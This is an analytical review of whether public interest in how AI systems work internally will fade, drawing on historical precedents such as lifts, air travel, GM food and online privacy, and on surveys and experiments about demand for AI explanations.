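*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at an Australian research institute. Two of them gave the clearest versions of the idea that a good track record can replace an explanation. One called explainability "just a temporary requirement until the risk is known". The other said explanations helped to establish how risky a system was but became unnecessary once it worked most of the time. Both were talking about how to assess a system and made no prediction about what the public will want.

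The essayist David Weinberger gives the idea a philosophical basis. In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), he points out that people who say in alarm "We don't know how it works" are also saying "It works!", which he considers the more important half. Nobody could untangle the causes of most everyday events, such as the presence of particular strangers at a crossing this morning. Machine learning can find useful patterns in such events by combining a great many tiny relationships. If no one can explain the resulting model, that may be because the world it describes is just as complicated. The Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019) reports Weinberger's view that, in return, we give up our insistence on always understanding how things happen.

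Weinberger calls for a change in attitude but doubts that it will happen at all, and he supports research on interpretability. His comparison with everyday accidents has a weakness that he nearly states himself. He writes that people call something an accident partly to give up on assigning responsibility for it. A woman refused a loan by her bank's model has no wish to do that, because somebody decided to use the model.

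Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* describes another of Weinberger's essays. He proposes that society decide what a system should optimise, for example whether a self-driving car should put safety before speed, and then judge it by its overall results. Regulators could do this without knowing the internals of a neural network. Knowles and Richards also want public trust to depend on institutions, though they would still require makers to explain their systems to experts. Respondents to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of 386 experts, *Human resilience in the age of AI* (2026), called for an "institutions-first" response to AI. The argument depends on these institutions existing, but people who call for them are not predicting that governments will build them.

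The economic premise, which comes from Sarkar, is that explanations cost money. Programmers have to spend time building the tools, and cloud companies charge by usage for the computing power to run them. Most uses of technology are also mundane. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which users rarely wanted media recommendations or search suggestions explained, and expects customers to prefer a cheaper or better model to a more explainable one. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, add that choosing an interpretable model may mean accepting a less accurate one, although Rudin disputes this for data such as credit histories.

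Not all buyers behave this way. Lu and colleagues interviewed someone who had worked on software that flagged high-risk patients. That person's team had sometimes chosen an explainable model over one that performed slightly better. In first meetings, buyers didn't seem to ask how accurate the algorithm was. They wanted to see and understand the interface and a few patients' risk profiles.

### Sarkar's crisis and what acceptance means

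Sarkar predicts an "explainability crisis", the point at which people want more explanation of machine intelligence than anyone can give them. The paper compares the responses to the five stages of grief:

- **Denial:** some researchers say that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict.
- **Anger:** some critics want to keep opaque systems out of risky uses altogether.
- **Bargaining:** some developers build simpler models, and legislators write rights to explanation.
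- **Depression:** newspaper columnists wish that someone would switch social media off.
- **Acceptance:** some researchers concede that a satisfactory explanation may not always be possible, and concentrate on what users can do with a system.

These groups exist side by side, so the comparison does not imply that everyone will end up in the last one. The people who have reached acceptance are researchers and designers, not the general public. A crisis of this kind can only happen if people keep wanting explanations, and Sarkar notes that gig workers have repeatedly gone on strike to demand that companies explain their algorithms.

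Sarkar is therefore a good source for the claim that customers won't pay for explanations, but not for the conclusion that they will stop caring how AI works. Someone may buy the cheaper of two phones and still dislike how its maker treats workers. The indifference of people choosing a film also doesn't show that people whose benefits have stopped will be indifferent.

### Three ways for concern to fade

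People might stop asking about the internals of AI for three reasons. They may be *satisfied*, because they have seen enough to think the risk is small. They may have *delegated* their concern, because they think the risk is real but trust experts to control it. Or they may be *resigned*. *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, a 2015 report on online privacy by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, defines resignation as believing that an undesirable outcome is inevitable and feeling powerless to stop it.

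All three produce the same silence, but they should differ in other ways:

| | Satisfied | Delegated | Resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say about the risk | It is small | It would be serious without inspectors | It is serious and nobody will stop it |
| What they do if checking or refusing becomes easy | Few bother | Few bother, but they object if inspectors lose their powers | Many do it |
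| How they react to a major failure | With surprise, and new questions about the system | With anger at the inspectors | With little surprise |

The argument from reliability predicts that people will stop asking how AI works because they are satisfied with it, and the premise about institutions predicts that they will leave the question to those institutions. People could also go quiet because they feel resigned, which neither predicts, and a forecast of public silence would then come true for the wrong reason. Researchers can distinguish these reasons by asking people more than whether they are worried, or by watching what they do when acting on a worry takes almost no effort or money.

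### Driverless lifts

Companies that sell automation like to cite the lift. Waymo, the self-driving car company, puts it first in its list *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream*.

Lifts originally frightened people for good reason. According to *The Evolution of Elevators*, frayed ropes and other failures caused so many accidents that factory owners hesitated to use them even for cargo. In 1852 Elisha Otis invented a brake that stopped the platform if the rope broke. Scientific American's *Hold the Elevator* (2013) recounts that his sales were poor until he demonstrated the brake at the New York world's fair in 1854. Seeing the brake work, rather than a long safety record, changed buyers' minds.

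Removing the operator took much longer. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, reports that the industry had a driverless lift by 1900, but that people took more than 50 years to accept it. They walked in, saw no operator and walked straight out. In 1945 New York's operators went on strike, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. Building owners then demanded a change. Manufacturers ran advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the lift, and they installed recorded voices and a large red stop button.

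Engineering problems, as well as public fear, contributed to the delay. In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the historian Lee Gray explains that early push-button elevators suited private houses and small apartment buildings, and people used them there. Tall buildings had fast elevators and heavy traffic, and engineers still had to work out how several cars could share the calls. Otis's engineers filed patents for such a system with an operator in February 1925 and for a version without one that May. In the second part of the history, Gray (2023) adds that the company began an ambitious publicity campaign the following year.

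The objections to automatic lifts also had little to do with the machinery. Pessimists Archive reproduces a 1953 newspaper report in which the head of a New York operators' union warned tenants that automatic lifts would not lower their rent, and that operators protected them from robbery and assault. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes passengers in the 1950s who struggled because they now had to work the lift themselves.

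Lifts therefore support the argument only in part. Passengers did become satisfied with lifts by using them, and they left the checking to inspectors. But they also got a brake they could understand and a button that stopped the car, and engineers always knew how lifts worked. The history of lifts shows that people can get used to a machine without a human operator, not that they will accept one that nobody understands. Medicines that doctors prescribed before anyone could explain how they worked are a closer precedent.

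### Air travel

Passengers also became used to aeroplanes, though the record that reassures them today includes some terrible failures. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in May 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights until the metal cracked. The test showed that the cause was metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they designed aircraft. By the end of the decade, more people were crossing the Atlantic by air than by sea.

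Few airline passengers could describe metal fatigue, and few need to. Delegation works well here because investigators find out what went wrong after a crash, and regulators can then order airlines to fix it. If no one could have explained why the Comets broke up, people could not have judged from a good record on other flights whether the next flight was safe.

People who have delegated their concern can also start caring again quickly. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, software that few passengers had heard of pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty sensor reading. Newspapers worldwide soon printed diagrams of how it worked. People also learned that the US regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and they were angry at the regulator as well as the company. One would expect this reaction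 from people who had delegated their concern and then found out that the experts had not done the checking.

### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

The argument over genetically modified (GM) food continued through decades of use. The first GM food crop, a tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994, and farmers began planting GM soya and maize on a large scale in 1996. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and later required labels on GM food. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food, but many European shops and governments continued to avoid GM food.

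One British product shows how acceptance can be lost. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled as GM, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. But in March of that year the government announced that BSE, a cattle disease, had probably infected people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. In 1998 a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory, a result that other scientists strongly disputed. Sales of the purée collapsed, and the shops stopped selling it in 1999. Nobody had shown that the purée had harmed anyone, but shoppers had less faith in the institutions telling them so.

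Americans eat far more GM food and have argued about it less, but satisfaction doesn't explain all of this. The federal government did not require labels until 2022, and many shoppers had no idea they were eating GM ingredients. People can't be reassured by a record they don't know exists, and the same applies to someone who doesn't know that software assessed their job application.

Nuclear power has an even longer record. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. But Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on a nuclear plant their country had already built, before the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants.

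Engineers understand in great detail how a reactor works, so the opposition can't come from a lack of explanations. People worry about rare disasters, about waste that will outlast them, and about whether they can believe those in charge. Both cases count against the premise that evidence of reliability removes concern. They also suggest that better explanations of AI's internals would not remove concern when what people really object to is the institutions.

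### Online privacy and digital resignation

People kept using online services while still objecting to their privacy practices. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) call it "digital resignation" when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

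Two American surveys allow a comparison over time. The 2015 report by Turow and his co-authors drew on telephone interviews with 1,506 internet users. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,014 people, conducted mostly online in the summer of 2022.

| | 2015 report | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree that a discount is a fair exchange for collecting data without their knowledge | 91% | 88% |
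| Disagree that free Wi-Fi makes it fair for a store to monitor what they do online there | 71% | 68% |
| Disagree that a store may build a picture of them to improve its service | 55% | 61% |
| Would give a supermarket personal data for discounts | 43% | 47% |

The change in method makes small differences meaningless, but people had clearly not come to approve of data collection after seven more years of it. In 2022, 80 per cent thought that what companies knew about them could hurt them, and only 18 per cent said they didn't care what companies learned. The wish to know how the system worked had also lasted, since 87 per cent wanted to understand how marketers used the information.

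Turow and colleagues classed 74 per cent of people as resigned in 2022, compared with more than half in the earlier report. A person counted as resigned if they agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them (91 per cent did) and that they had little of it (79 per cent did). If the two answers were unrelated, 72 per cent (0.91 × 0.79) would still agree with both. Since nearly everyone wants control, the 74 per cent figure mostly measures how many people feel they lack it.

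It is less certain that resignation is why people give up their data. In the 2022 survey, 81 per cent of those who accepted the supermarket's offer were resigned, but the overall figures imply that about 68 per cent of the others were too. The 2015 report found no statistical relationship between being resigned and taking the discount. Most people are resigned whatever they decide, and some who take the discount may simply want it. Only 46 per cent in 2022 said trying to protect their data made no difference, so many of the "resigned" had not given up completely.

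A better test came in 2021, when Apple made apps ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps. Estimates of how many agreed varied widely, but most were below half. This shows that many people had done nothing about tracking for years despite not wanting it. Refusing took only one tap, though, so it doesn't show that they felt strongly.

In 2022, 84 per cent of people with more than a bachelor's degree were resigned, compared with 70 per cent of those with a high-school education or less. The 2015 report also found that people who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. Telling people how a system works may only show them how little they can do about it, unless they also have some power to object.

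Researchers have begun to describe something similar with AI. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, find "AI resignation" among adolescents, who expect to depend on AI and to have less power to act. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, write about how institutions lead people to accept data collection as inevitable. People can also expect AI to become normal without wanting it. In company surveys reported by Fortune (2026), many workers avoided their employers' AI tools, while half of Americans thought that managing money without AI would soon feel outdated.

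Resignation may eventually become hard to distinguish from satisfaction. Turow and colleagues expect people a generation from now to take it for granted that they must give up personal data. Someone who has never known an alternative may sincerely say that they don't mind. If so, the public could stop caring how AI works inside as new generations replace older ones, without any evidence that AI had become more reliable.

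### What separates the cases

Four differences might explain why some technologies became ordinary and others didn't.

| | Can users see failures? | Can they avoid the technology? | Who visibly benefits? | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Yes, at once | Sometimes, by the stairs | Passengers | Regular inspection |
| Air travel | Yes, crashes are public | Usually | Passengers | Certification and investigation of accidents |
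| GM food | No, any harm would be slow | Only if it carries a label | Mostly farmers and seed companies | Strict in Europe, lighter in the US |
| Nuclear power | Rarely, but they can be disastrous | No | Everyone on the grid, while neighbours bear more of the risk | Strict |
| Online tracking | Rarely | Hardly | Advertisers, and users of free services | Weak in the US |

Strict regulation isn't enough to end public concern, since Europe regulated GM food more strictly than America and argued about it more. Public concern may even lead to stricter regulation. It helps if people trust the regulator, but the British government's record on beef safety made that difficult.

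Visible failures seem to matter more, although they also cause alarm. A passenger knows at once whether a lift has stopped at the right floor, so every uneventful ride is some evidence that the lift works. People can eat GM food for twenty years without learning anything about its long-term effects from their own experience. Benefits and choice also matter. The tomato purée sold while it was cheaper and clearly labelled, and many people who refuse GM food fly on holiday.

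People remember these five cases because they turned out dramatically, so the cases can't show which difference was decisive. But they suggest that it's a mistake to make one forecast for all AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday chose to use it, benefits from it and will notice if the hotel doesn't exist. Concern about that sort of AI could well fade as it did with lifts. The woman whose bank refused her a loan didn't choose the software, can't tell whether it was wrong about her, and may see it benefit only the bank. Her position is closer to that of people whom companies track online, who stayed concerned even as they lost their sense of control.

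### Whether a record can form in time

The argument assumes that a system stays the same long enough for people to learn to trust it. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) argues that people came to trust earlier technologies gradually, by using them, and that AI is arriving too fast for this. The paper says the telephone took 78 years to reach 50 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Sunny's study had only seven participants and can't test the claim, but the history of lifts is consistent with it.

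Fast adoption also helps the other side, because millions of users can uncover common faults within days. The harder problem is that the product keeps changing. One of Lu and colleagues' interviewees asked when anyone really has a complete assessment of a system that changes over time. The interviewee who wanted explanations only until the risk was clear also said that developers can't control whether a system still works in ten years and shouldn't really care. But if the risk changes after they stop looking, the record that made explanation unnecessary is out of date.

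Defenders of the forecast can reply that people trust the maker and the regulator rather than a particular version of a product. Passengers board a new type of aircraft in its first week because older types were safe and the authorities have approved it. The 737 MAX shows why this trust can be dangerous. It took its name and much of its reputation from aircraft that had flown since the 1960s, and Boeing presented it as so similar that pilots of the earlier model needed no simulator training. But the MAX had software that the older aircraft didn't have, so their safety record was no guide to the risks of that software. A new version of a language model gets its reputation from earlier versions in much the same way.

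Concern can also fade for one generation of machines and return with the next. According to Eurozine, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a conversation between two computer scientists in 1987 in which the magazine's editor remarked that complex programs were often impenetrable even to the people who had written them. Most people then relied on such software for decades without asking how it worked. The worry returned when machine learning began to make decisions that people used to make.

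### Reasons that a good record cannot supply

Some people want to know how a system reached a decision even if they believe it is reliable. After trying a simulated loan system, one of Sunny's participants said that real life is more than numbers and that they would just talk to someone at the bank.

An essay on an LSE blog compares defences of opaque machine learning with a failed argument in American law. Some conservative Supreme Court justices had argued that people who accepted government benefits also had to accept that the government might end them without explanation. The Court rejected this argument in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* in 1985. James Loudermill, a security guard, had written on his job application that he had no felony conviction. His employer found one and dismissed him for dishonesty without hearing him first. He said he had thought the offence was only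 a misdemeanour. The Court held that before dismissing someone in his position, a public employer must tell him the charge, explain its evidence and let him give his side.

The ruling would have been the same even if the employer had been right about 99 out of 100 people it dismissed. People want to be able to respond to a decision about themselves, and correct decisions about others don't let them do that. If this is a large part of why people ask for explanations, the argument's first premise is false for decisions of this kind.

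The objection gives good grounds to expect that people will keep wanting reasons, but much weaker grounds to expect that they will keep wanting to know about model internals. Loudermill needed to know the charge and the evidence, not how his employer's mind worked. An institution that uses AI could give the equivalent without disclosing the model's parameters, as the bank could for a refused loan. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* argues that people naturally distrust a model whose rules make no intuitive sense, but that explaining the rules doesn't justify them. To judge whether the rules are justified, people need to know why the model's developers made the choices they did, which documentation could record.

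### When concern fades and the danger remains

Even if people do stop asking how AI works inside, that would not show they were right to stop. Leaded petrol is an example. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the fuel's lead additive. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, some cities banned the fuel, and the additive's maker suspended sales. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, though it recommended further study. Sales resumed and the public lost interest.

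For about forty years, the industry paid the scientists who did most of the research on the lead additive's safety. People could see only that the petrol worked well in their cars. The lead was damaging children's brains, but too gradually for any parent to connect the harm with traffic. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people carried far more lead than was natural. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

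Supporters of delegation can rightly say that the public did not need to understand the chemistry, and that independent scientists should have kept studying it. But someone has to pay those scientists and give them access, and governments have less reason to do so when voters have lost interest. The few people a system harms then have a harder time getting attention from the many it serves well. With AI, this would affect rejected applicants and anyone else whose cases are too unusual to spoil a good overall record.

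The three kinds of fading differ most in how people respond when the government wants to cut an inspector's budget. People who have delegated their concern will defend the inspector because they rely on the inspector's work. People who are satisfied may see the cut as a saving. People who are resigned may dislike the cut but don't expect their objections to make any difference.

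## What surveys and behaviour show about the wish to understand AI

Public interest in how AI works inside can fade only if it already exists. In two research projects from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people said how much they cared about explanations and what they would give up to get them.

### What people said before ChatGPT

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total, none of them AI experts. In the first, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each one "is explainable, even if it performs accurately". "Explainable" meant that someone could explain the AI's decisions in non-technical terms. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising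 photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average importance ratings of 3.70 and 3.68, where 3 meant "moderately important". In another study, 84 people rated different versions of the same five decisions, such as who should get a vaccine or a job. Ratings rose by 0.85 when more was at stake and by 0.49 when there was not enough for everyone.

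In one of the studies, researchers tested the idea that people ask for explanations mainly because they lack evidence that AI is reliable. They told 261 Americans about AI models that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants thought explanations slightly less important for the more accurate models, but the average rating never fell below 3.72. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because people have little reason to trust a model that is wrong one time in ten, and reading that a model is accurate is different from using it for years without trouble.

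People answered differently when an explanation meant giving up accuracy. In the last two studies, 112 and 1,344 people moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. The published statistics imply that the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have been on the side of explanation. The question also slightly favoured accuracy, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless.

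High stakes made people rate explanations as more important and also made them readier to sacrifice them for accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues call these attitudes "capricious", but the two results are compatible, because a person can badly want an explanation and want a correct decision even more. Suppose accuracy is worth *a* to someone and an explanation is worth *e*, and the stakes *s* multiply both. The explanation is then worth *se*, and accuracy is worth *s*(*a* − *e*) more. With *a* = 3 and *e* = 2, raising the stakes from 1 to 10 raises the value of the explanation from 2 to 20 and accuracy's lead from 1 to 10.

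### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and vote on it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day juries of 18 people each, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors compared three types of AI system in four settings. The table shows how many of the 36 preferred each system.

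| System | Diagnosing strokes | Matching donor kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as a human expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than a human expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' comments suggest that they cared about what a person could do with an explanation. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. But a rejected job applicant could use the reasons to do better next time. Jurors also suspected that the records used in recruitment and criminal justice were biased, and they doubted that there was a single best person for a job, which made accuracy less meaningful. High stakes can't explain this pattern, because a stroke and a criminal charge are both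 serious.

By these standards, a refused loan is more like a rejected job application than a stroke, because the applicant can act on the reasons and the bank's records may be wrong. But the jurors did not consider loans, and some of the contrast may come from the witnesses they heard. The witnesses in the medical settings included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other two settings were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, rather than people the systems would assess.

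In the vote on recruitment, 20 of the 36 jurors chose the system that offered a partial explanation. The explanation covered which factors mattered but not how the system used them. Many of these jurors may have been content with reasons and had no wish to trace the whole calculation, though that system was also more accurate than the fully explained one. The two juries differed here as well, with 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors choosing the partially explained system and the Manchester jurors splitting evenly among the three systems.

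Neither project offered people the option of having a human check the AI. A 2026 Quinnipiac University poll did. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 81 per cent of Americans wanted both an AI and a doctor to evaluate medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone. An explanation might help the doctor check the AI, but most of these people seem to have wanted the doctor with or without an explanation.

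### Whether people look at explanations

All these answers cost nothing to give. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, has studied what people do when they can choose whether to see an explanation and real money depends on the decision. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) describes two experiments. In the main one, online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender:

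1. The participant read about two unemployed people who each wanted an interest-free loan of $10,000.
2. An AI had rated one of them a low risk and the other a high risk. Some participants saw this prediction automatically, and others could choose whether to see it.
3. Most participants could also choose whether to see an explanation of the prediction.
4. The participant either followed the AI and approved only the low-risk borrower, or overrode it and approved both.
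5. If the computer selected that participant's response, the lender carried out the decision.

Half the participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. The others received $1.00 only if the borrower repaid. Chan's registration of the trial, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), gives a planned sample of 2,500. It also lists several ways of presenting the choice. Some participants received a hint that the AI might use financial information, some received a hint that it might use demographic information, and some received no hint.

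About 80 per cent of participants chose to see an AI's risk scores for borrowers, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. A bonus tied to loan repayment accounted for part of this gap. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that participants with this bonus were more eager to see the scores but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. They avoided it most when they knew it might mention race and gender. When the researcher, Chan, replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even, the difference almost vanished.

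These participants had good reason to expect that learning how the AI decided would force them to choose between the larger bonus and a clear conscience. People who learned that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower were 7.4 percentage points (40.6 per cent) more likely to approve both loans, which implies a rise from about 18 to about 26 per cent.

Other participants disapproved of this. They could pay one cent to remove a dollar from the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation, and they imposed penalties 51 per cent higher on those who had chosen not to find out. People can skip explanations themselves and still think that others in their position ought to read them. A survey question about whether AI should be explainable would measure that belief, but not whether people read the explanations they are offered.

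More than half the participants skipped the explanation, so a nine-point gap can't explain most of the skipping. Some may not have expected to learn anything useful. Bunt and colleagues, whom Sarkar cites, found a similar lack of interest in explanations in everyday software in 2012. But little is at stake in a film recommendation, and it is more surprising that so many people skipped an explanation when someone else's $10,000 loan depended on their decision.

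### Paying less for a more useful explanation

Chan's second experiment suggests that people are poor judges of when an explanation would help them. Participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing whether a real borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the borrower a high risk, and participants could pay to see one line naming the main feature behind that label.

Chan used a standard procedure to measure how much the explanation was worth to participants. Each person bids the most they would pay, and the computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the person buys the explanation at that price. Because the bid determines whether they buy but not how much they pay, they gain nothing by bidding more or less than the explanation is worth to them.

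Every participant bid twice. According to Chan's registration of this experiment, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), between the two bids they read a private note saying that the borrower had spent a two-year gap in employment on an accredited training course. The AI did not have this information, and it had been trained on records in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job.

An example with invented numbers shows how the note made the explanation much more valuable. Suppose 70 per cent of borrowers with this label default, whatever the main reason for the label. Guessing "default" every time is right 70 per cent of the time, and knowing the reason doesn't improve on that. Now suppose the note reveals that the gap was harmless, so the chance of default is only 20 per cent if the gap caused the label, but still 70 per cent if something else did. If the two causes are equally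 likely, the overall chance of default is 45 per cent, so someone without the explanation guesses "repaid" and is right 55 per cent of the time. Someone with the explanation guesses "repaid" when the gap was the cause and is right 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise guesses "default" and is right 70 per cent of the time. Their average is 75 per cent, so the explanation now adds 20 percentage points of accuracy, when before the note it added none.

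Participants' bids instead fell by 25.6 per cent. Among participants who had seen a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fit together, bids rose by 23.7 per cent. This group also bid twice, so the fall doesn't seem to have happened just because the first round satisfied people's curiosity.

Sarkar expects customers to choose cheaper or better models over more explainable ones, and Chan's results suggest they will. The results also suggest that these choices poorly measure the value of explanations. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant was on parental leave has private information that makes an explanation useful, but may not think to look at the explanation.

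People who use chatbots often don't check the answers, let alone the reasons. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had, in the previous week, acted on an AI answer without checking it. The polling company Morning Consult interviewed 1,501 adults for it between 27 and 30 May 2026. Some of those answers were presumably about recipes and some about medicines, and only the unchecked answers about medicines would be worrying. A better measure of interest in reasons would be how often users open the reasoning summaries that many chatbots offer, which the companies could easily count.

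### More use without more confidence

The argument that concern will fade relies on people gaining confidence as they use AI. At any one time, the people who use AI most also trust it most. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 American adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Some or a lot of trust was reported by 80 per cent of daily users, 73 per cent of weekly users, 56 per cent of occasional users and 20 per cent of people who never used AI in their personal lives. NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other.

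The figures could also mean that people who already trust AI choose to use it. One way to tell is to look at what happens as more people start. NORC found that daily users grew from 14 to 21 per cent of adults between April and November 2025, weekly users from 12 to 16 per cent and occasional users from 23 to 26 per cent, while those who never used AI fell from 51 to 38 per cent. If using AI gives people the level of trust typical of other users, overall trust should have been

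$$0.14\times 80+0.12\times 73+0.23\times 56+0.51\times 20\approx 43\text{ per cent}$$

in April and, by the same sum with the later shares, about 51 per cent in November. That is a rise of eight points in seven months. NORC asked about trust only in November, so its own data can't confirm the rise.

A longer series from Rutgers University suggests that people did not become more confident in AI as its use spread. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* compares a survey of 4,767 people in late 2024 with one of 5,154 people between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent, but confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed, ending at 46 per cent. Confidence in AI's intentions differs from trust in its information, and Rutgers used a non-random online sample, although the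 researchers weighted it to match the population. Still, if use reliably made people more confident, confidence should have risen noticeably when use rose by 22 percentage points.

Although the average held steady, confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Experience of the same chatbots seems unlikely to have had opposite effects on the two parties, so much of this change probably came from politics.

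Smaller studies show that experience can change people's views in either direction. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. By contrast, in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) report a field trial on a French automated investment adviser in which returning users were less likely than first-time users to accept the recommended portfolio. They caution that this doesn't show that experience caused the difference.

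People who use AI often see it fail. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of 2,519 American adults surveyed from 7 to 16 October 2025 had received a wrong answer from AI that sounded real. Three-quarters knew that even a definitive answer might be wrong. People who have learned this use AI better, but they haven't become more confident in it.

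### Concern about AI in general

Several organisations have asked Americans about their concerns about AI more than once. Pew Research Center first asked in 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, and *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) summarises the results. Gallup and Bentley University began a series in 2023 (Gallup, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated questions from April 2025, with a sample of 1,397 according to The Decoder. The most detailed source is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 1,330 adults interviewed between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 interviewed between 16 June and 19 July. 1,241 people took part both times.

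| Source | Opinion | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Kikuchi | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 50% (June 2025) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| NORC | AI will make American society worse over the next 20 years | 51% (August 2025) | 54% (November 2025) |
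| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the United States over ten years will be negative | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (summer 2026) |

Concern about AI has fluctuated but not faded. It fell by nine points in Gallup's surveys between 2023 and 2025, while trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent to roughly 31 per cent, judging by the shares who expressed distrust in Gallup (2025). A year later, concern had returned almost to its 2023 level. Just Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026), however, reports that optimism grew between the autumn of 2025 and a survey of 1,000 American adults in January 2026, though people still worried about safety.

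The changes in NORC's and Annenberg's figures are small enough to be chance. Annenberg's margin of error for a change between its two surveys is nearly five points in either direction. If concern faded by one point a year, two surveys of that size would have to be about five years apart to detect it.

These questions are also weak evidence of interest in model internals, because people worry about AI for many other reasons. The largest change Annenberg found was in opposition to new data centres nearby, which rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. It also found that 58 per cent expected AI to harm employment and 69 per cent expected it to harm privacy and data security. A perfect explanation of how a model works would leave someone who fears for their job just as worried. The last of these surveys ended on 1 August 2026, so none of them covers the autumn, when the dangers of AI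 became a more prominent public issue. A rise in concern since then wouldn't show that people had become more curious about how models work.

### Questions that come closer to the internals

Quinnipiac has asked more than once whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI". In March 2026, 76 per cent of people said they were not, a figure that AI Directory (2026) describes as unchanged. This is the closest these American polls come to a repeated measure of the wish for explanations, and it shows no sign of fading. But a bank could become more transparent about its use of AI by stating in its letters that software assessed the application, without telling the applicant how the software reached its result.

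In the Rutgers survey, 76 per cent of respondents wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and the same share wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. Fewer than 6 per cent disagreed.

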